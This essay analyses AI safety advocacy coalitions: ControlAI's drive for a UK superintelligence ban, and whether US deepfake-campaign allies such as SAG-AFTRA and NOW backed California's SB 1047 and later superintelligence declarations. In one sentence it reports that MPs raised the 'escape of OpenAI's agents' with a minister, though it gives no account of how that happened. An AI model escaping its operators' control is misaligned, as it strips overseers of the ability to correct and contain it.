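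These events cannot explain the growth of support up to that summer. The superintelligence statement had more than 100 signatories by December 2025. Alfour reported 112 early in 2026 in *The spectre haunting the AI safety community*, and there were 125 by 5 May. Growth was already slowing, from about nine new signatories a month for the first hundred to about four a month between February and May. After the Hugging Face incident, Sobel still wrote of "over 125" supporters, though he may have been using an old figure.

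The bill was also under way before the incidents. By May, ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* had announced that supporters would soon introduce it.

The briefings are a better explanation for these signatures, since about three in five probably followed a meeting with ControlAI. lgonza and the co-author attributed another five to ten to the more than 10,000 emails that members of the public sent through ControlAI's mailing list. They acknowledged that some politicians might have reached the same view unaided, because AI was so often in the news, but argued that ControlAI must have been the main cause, since no other country's legislators had spoken out in such numbers. Their argument is reasonable about news coverage, which was worldwide. But Britain also had the first AI safety summit, the AI Security Institute and a governing party that had promised regulation, and any of these could have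 made its legislators more receptive.

The incidents are a more likely cause of what happened in September. On the 11th, more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, asking him to support Sobel's bill and to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to pursue an international agreement. The signatories came from parties including Labour, the Conservatives, the Liberal Democrats and the Scottish National Party, and 15 were former ministers, according to Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*. Miotti, in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, emphasised that this was three days after Coxon's warning, and presented the letter as evidence that governments can move quickly once they understand the danger.

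The timing is weaker evidence than Miotti suggested. ControlAI already had at least 88 supporters in the two Houses, so it could have found 70 signatories without persuading anyone new. Four of the five people Stan names had signed the superintelligence statement by May. They were McDonnell, Foster, Goldsmith and Robin Butler, the former head of the civil service. The fifth, the broadcaster Floella Benjamin, had not. McDonnell and Foster had also endorsed the deepfake statement.

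The demand had changed from binding regulation to a ban on building superintelligence. The summer's events may well have made existing supporters more willing to back a ban, but having a bill to support may also have done so.

The incidents seem to have had more effect on politicians outside ControlAI's list. On 4 September the Commons science committee raised the escape of OpenAI's agents with the AI minister (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). The former cabinet minister Darren Jones wrote an open letter urging the United Nations to intervene in the development of superintelligence. According to Nation.Cymru's *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules*, the Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, planned to call for a global treaty to pause superintelligent AI, with an international agency to enforce it. Neither Jones nor Davey had signed either of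 ControlAI's statements. ControlAI may have briefed them or their staff, but that summer's news would have been reason enough for them to act.

Burnham himself did part of what the September letter had asked, which was to use the G20 for an agreement on superintelligence. WSOC-TV (2026) reported that on 30 November he told a committee of MPs that AI was at a "tipping point" and that he wanted the G20 countries to sign a "Manchester compact" on human control of AI in November 2027. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* attributed his concern to conversations with the AI Security Institute and the heads of AI companies, and mentioned a recent cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions. He put AI at the top of the G20's agenda, but proposed four guardrails, including human control and independent checks on developers, rather than a prohibition.

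## Did the American allies move on to catastrophic risk?

In Britain the deepfake campaign mainly recruited legislators, but in the United States it recruited organisations. Its partners from outside AI safety included the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the National Organization for Women (NOW) and several charities and campaign groups.

Three later campaigns gave these partners a chance to support action on catastrophic AI risk: a 2024 California bill on AI disasters, the Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025, and the Pro-Human AI Declaration in March 2026. SAG-AFTRA and NOW both lobbied for the bill, and SAG-AFTRA later endorsed the Declaration. Most of the other partners are not known to have supported any of the three.

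### California's bill on AI disasters

State senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 was the first serious attempt in the United States to make AI companies legally responsible for preventing a catastrophe. The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to models that took more than $100 million and 10^26 arithmetic operations to train. Before training one, a developer would have had to protect it from theft, be able to shut it down completely, and write a safety protocol that included tests for dangerous abilities. The developer could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling "critical harm". Critical harm meant mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It also included damage on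 that scale by a model acting with little human oversight, if a person who did the same would have committed a crime. Outside auditors would have checked compliance every year, and the state's Attorney General could have sued developers who broke the rules.

Like the supply-chain liability that deepfake campaigners proposed, the bill would have put duties on developers and on companies that rent out computing power. Those companies would have had to assess whether their largest customers meant to train a covered model. The bill also avoided two weaknesses of the deepfake proposals, because its duties began before training and its clause on models acting with little oversight did not assume a malicious user. But it would not have directly helped actors or women whose images had been faked, so allies from the deepfake campaign needed a wider reason to support it.

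In California, outside organisations can sponsor a bill, which means they help develop and promote it. *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, names three sponsors of SB 1047: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, a progressive group that wants the public to share in AI's benefits. According to *SB 1047 our side of the story*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Economic Security California Action got involved through a deal under which the bill would also create CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers. If so, the safety groups won that ally by putting something it wanted into the bill, without first campaigning on its issue.

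The Senate gave the bill final approval by 29 votes to 9 at the end of August. The bill's sponsors said that 77% of Californian voters supported it. According to Astral Codex Ten, a poll whose wording both sides had agreed on found 62% for and 25% against.

### What SAG-AFTRA and NOW did

Both organisations urged Governor Gavin Newsom to sign the bill. The Verge's *Actors union and women's groups push Gavin Newsom to sign AI safety bill* (2024) published their letters on 11 September, along with one from Fund Her, which helps progressive women win office in California. The union had also asked its 160,000 members to support the bill. In *Gov. Newsom Fails to Protect Women*, written when the bill failed, NOW's president, Christian Nunes, accused the governor of siding with "unregulated Big Tech".

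Before SB 1047, SAG-AFTRA had never backed an AI bill outside its own industry, according to The Verge's *Hollywood is coming out in force for California’s AI safety bill*. The union was tracking 18 other AI bills that year, mainly on digital replicas, deepfakes and copyright. An article in its summer magazine described its AI priorities at length but did not mention SB 1047. The closest topic it covered was the union's support for a Senate roadmap that included standards for testing potential AI harms. So the union probably took up the bill late, months after it had joined the deepfake coalition.

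Its leaders went further than the letter. On 24 September more than 125 people from the entertainment business signed an appeal to Newsom, including the union's president, Fran Drescher, its chief negotiator, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, and 12 members of its national board. They wrote that SB 1047 "is not about protecting artists — it's about protecting everyone". Newsom had recently visited the union's headquarters to sign two bills it wanted on digital replicas, so these leaders were publicly pressing a governor who had just helped them. Their support for the bill is therefore better evidence of commitment than a signature on a general declaration would be.

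NOW's letter referred to expert warnings "about how dangerous this incredible technology can be" without responsible development. Nunes added that the dangers would fall disproportionately on vulnerable groups, including women.

The sponsors' release on the veto, *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), lists none of the other deepfake partners among the bill's supporters. But the list is incomplete, and an international charity such as Plan International had little reason to lobby the governor of California.

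### How the deepfake laws helped the governor

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether a system was used in high-risk settings. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

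He also wrote that the legislature had sent him "thoughtful proposals" on current risks, including deepfakes, and that in the past 30 days he had signed more than a dozen bills on "specific, known risks". He used these laws to defend himself against the charge of doing nothing, much as Leahy's worry about symbolic laws would suggest. Advocates of bridge issues expect a first law to make the next one easier.

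Before the veto, a person in touch with SB 1047's Hollywood supporters told The Verge that some felt Newsom had "played them" by signing the replica bills with great fanfare, so that people would think he had signed every AI bill they cared about. Others still trusted him, the person said. Press coverage added to the confusion when Crimmins, in *Hollywood calls on Newsom to sign latest California AI bill*, wrongly wrote that SB 1047 would "further limit deepfakes".

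The deepfake laws made it easier for Newsom to refuse SB 1047, but they probably did not cause the veto. Google, Meta, OpenAI and several prominent investors opposed the bill, as did Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, and Newsom had said publicly that he wanted to keep California's dominance in AI.

### The Statement and the Declaration

The Future of Life Institute organised the Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025. Its signatories called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing it. The institute described them as AI researchers, faith leaders, business pioneers, policymakers, national security staff and actors. It didn't mention unions or women's organisations, but a one-sentence publicity description is weak evidence of who was on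 a long list of signatories. Because individuals signed the Statement, a union or charity could not easily have signed as an organisation.

*The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, published in March 2026, likewise called for a prohibition on superintelligence until it is shown to be safe. But it was much broader, with a preamble and five sections, and organisations could endorse it, as SAG-AFTRA did. Nunes, who had spoken for NOW in 2024, and Kate McCarthy of the Women's Media Center signed only as individuals.

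In the table, a blank cell means that the partner's position is unknown. It does not mean that the partner refused.

| Partner in the deepfake campaign | SB 1047, September 2024 | Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Pro-Human AI Declaration, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAG-AFTRA | Wrote to the governor and appealed to its members; leaders signed the artists' letter | | Endorsed as an organisation |
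| National Organization for Women | Wrote to the governor; president condemned the veto | | Nunes signed as an individual |
| Women's Media Center | | | McCarthy signed as an individual |
| Artist Rights Alliance | | | |
| Plan International | | | |
| Equality Now | | | |
| Christian Partnership | | | |
| Alliance to Counter Crime Online | | | |

An organisation could endorse the Declaration without making superintelligence a priority. The text opposes a race to replace people, including creative workers, with AI, which is also the actors' complaint. Project Liberty Institute, a technology policy organisation, signed in support of the "animating vision" but said some provisions on liability needed more work. It is unclear from SAG-AFTRA's signature whether the union agreed with every clause or cared mainly about those on work.

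The Declaration's aims, as its supporters described them, were also popular. In the Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026), published on the Declaration's website, more than eight in ten of 1,004 likely voters favoured human oversight of AI when choosing between pairs of opposing statements. The institute summarised the choice as between a "pro-human" future and a race "focused on human replacement". Few people would pick the second, so the poll is weak evidence of support for any particular prohibition.

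### How the actors' union got there

SAG-AFTRA was fighting deepfakes more than four years before the Future of Life Institute and ControlAI launched their coalition. In September 2019 its executive director, David White, urged Newsom to sign AB 602, a California bill against people and companies that create and distribute sexual deepfakes, according to Variety's *SAG-AFTRA Urges Gavin Newsom to Sign Law Punishing ‘Deep Fake’ Videos* (2019). Newsom signed it, and SAG-AFTRA noted that many of the victims were its own members.

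The 2023 strike had a larger effect on the union. SAG-AFTRA says it walked out that July partly because the studios refused to offer adequate protection against AI, and the strike lasted 118 days. Jason George, a board member who had helped negotiate the settlement, cited that experience to explain the members' support for SB 1047. "We're the canaries in the coal mine", he told The Verge, and he said actors had become acutely aware of how much AI would change everything. His concern went beyond acting jobs, since he also compared Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google to warn about AI, with the remorseful physicist in the film *Oppenheimer*.

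The union's letter to Newsom comes closest to explicitly linking deepfakes and catastrophic risk. In it, the union warned of biological weapons and AI-enabled attacks on infrastructure, and cited pornographic deepfakes of its members and the theft of their likenesses to show that it knew "all too well" what AI could do. This supports one part of the case for bridge issues, that a group harmed by AI in one way may find warnings of other harms more believable. But the members would have suffered that harm even without the Campaign to Ban Deepfakes, and neither George nor the other leaders The Verge quoted gave the campaign any credit.

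The campaign may still have helped by putting people in touch. Encode Justice belonged to the deepfake coalition alongside SAG-AFTRA and then sponsored SB 1047. Dean Ball, a policy writer who opposed the bill, claimed that Encode Justice had recruited more than a hundred of the union's members to support it. That would be a plausible example of carry-over, but Ball did not connect the recruitment with the coalition, and Encode Justice's young activists could have approached famous actors without it. The bill's sponsors were asking anyone with an audience to help. On their page *Help spread the word!*, they invited creators to post short videos and offered talking points or a draft script. But The Verge's anonymous contact said that one of the actors wrote the artists' letter and that many of the signatories had read the whole bill.

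### Why NOW joined

The deepfake campaign is more likely to have influenced NOW's position on catastrophic risk than the union's. Max Tegmark, one of the best-known advocates of action on extinction risk, had already interviewed Nunes for the campaign. NOW's usual work on reproductive rights, equal pay and family leave would not have led it to a bill on dangerous AI models.

Nunes gave a different explanation. She told The Verge that NOW was worried about how unregulated AI could affect women, and that she saw SB 1047 as part of a broader effort to hold the largest technology companies accountable. In her statement on the veto, she recalled that Congress had failed to regulate social media in its early days, when lawmakers could not foresee that people would use it as "a weapon of hate" against women and minorities. She did not mention weapons of mass destruction, loss of control or deepfakes.

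Her account suggests that NOW carried over a general demand that companies answer for the harm they cause, which was also the principle behind supply-chain liability. That demand is easier to extend to SB 1047 than to a ban on superintelligence, because a ban is meant to prevent the harm altogether. This may be one reason NOW itself is not known to have endorsed either of the later texts, though Nunes signed the Declaration.

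### Groups that came by other routes

Many organisations supported the same measures without joining the deepfake coalition. The sponsors of SB 1047 named eight unions and civic groups among the bill's supporters, but only SAG-AFTRA and NOW were on the coalition's published list. The other six were the service workers' union SEIU, the food workers' union UFCW, the Iron Workers, the California Federation of Labor Unions, the Latino Community Foundation and Parents Together. Unions had reasons unrelated to fake images to resist AI companies, including the threat to their members' jobs.

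Some of these outsiders were closer to the safety groups' thinking than the deepfake allies were. Fund Her warned Newsom of a "race to develop the first independent thinking AI", after which it would be too late to impose guardrails. Neither SAG-AFTRA nor NOW is known to have described loss of control so directly. Fund Her's president, Valerie McGinty, explained her position by comparing AI with social media, whose harm to children had been hard to reverse.

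Parents' groups made similar arguments. ParentsTogether Action (2024) told Newsom that families were always "playing catch up" with threats to their children, such as social media and gun violence. Encode's *SB 53 Coalition Letter* (2025) made the same comparison in support of Wiener's narrower successor bill, which passed. Parents could extend that argument from social media to chatbots, and then to more powerful systems, without any interest in deepfakes. Parents RISE!, a parents' group, and David's Legacy Foundation, which campaigns against cyberbullying, later endorsed the Declaration.

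The Declaration's other early endorsers included the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, the American Federation of Teachers, the Congress of Christian Leaders and the Institute for Family Studies. None of them is on the deepfake coalition's published list. SAG-AFTRA belongs to the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, and may have joined the Declaration because other unions were doing so. The Future of Life Institute may instead have approached SAG-AFTRA because they had worked together in 2024. Nobody involved has said publicly which it was.

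The National Association of Voice Actors (NAVA), which was not a partner, took the clearest step from a deepfake law to a bill on dangerous models. On 19 September 2024 its president, Tim Friedlander, and a fellow of the Center for AI and Digital Policy wrote to Governor Newsom. NAVA's *Governor Newsom Time for AI to progress* (2024) thanked him for signing the election deepfake law AB 2839 and in the next paragraph asked him to sign SB 1047. It gave general reasons about trust, transparency and the industry's failure to regulate itself. Accountable Tech, which ran its own campaign against election deepfakes that year, also sponsored a petition for SB 1047 that more than 7,000 people signed.

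### Support without the same fear

Ball thought such alliances would damage the AI safety movement. He wrote that the actors knew little about catastrophic risk, that some dismissed it, and that they would support anything that "hurts AI" because they disliked the technology. He argued that if safety groups kept allying with unions and campaigners against disinformation, they could become a general anti-AI movement and lose people who favoured technological progress but took safety seriously.

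He was right about some of them. The comedian Adam Conover endorsed the bill in a video, but he also called much of the talk of a robot uprising "fluff and BS and marketing" in it. He supported the bill because he thought the billionaires who run the industry were causing real risks and doing too little to prevent them. But George and the actor Sean Astin had thought specifically about the most powerful models. Astin told Newsom that no other bill would regulate the largest ones.

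Astral Codex Ten, whose author sided with the safety groups, was also suspicious of the union at first. The union's first letter gave him the impression that it would support almost any law against AI, however distant from its members' concerns, but he found more specific interest in existential risk in the artists' letter. He welcomed the prospect of alliances with the left. He thought that when people worried about catastrophe opposed large companies over SB 1047, they answered the accusation that they were helping those companies advertise their products.

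After the veto of SB 1047, Rob Wiblin, a host of the *80,000 Hours* podcast, asked whether people worried about existential risk should join a "popular front" behind a single bill that also dealt with actors' and unions' concerns, disinformation and AI ethics. The Declaration of 2026 resembles that idea, though it is a statement of principles, not a bill. Legislators could vote on SB 1047 without knowing why actors supported it, so allies who did not share the worry about existential risk could still help pass it. Their different motives matter more once an AI company or a government offers the allies what they want and leaves out the coalition's other demands.

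SAG-AFTRA's conduct shows how that could happen. In March 2026, the month the Declaration appeared, the union also welcomed the Trump administration's national framework for AI policy. According to Fox News' *Hollywood union praises Trump's AI policy protections human creativity*, it wanted leadership in AI to go "hand in hand with strong protections for human creativity". TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA ‘Strongly Supports’ Trump’s AI Policy Framework, Says Members ‘Deserve Protection’* connects the endorsement with the union's call for Congress to pass the NO FAKES Act, which would protect the makers of general AI models from liability for replicas. The union could support both the framework and the Declaration without contradicting itself, but its practical demands still concerned voices and likenesses.

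When Crabtree-Ireland called AI an "existential threat", he meant a threat to his members' "livelihood and art". Bloomberg Law's *Actors Union Pushes for Tax On AI Film Characters to Curb Use* (2026) reported on 28 March that he had called collective bargaining the fastest and most effective way to regulate AI. The union was negotiating a new contract with the studios at the time. Bargaining can limit how studios use digital actors, but it gives the union no say over whether anyone builds superintelligence.
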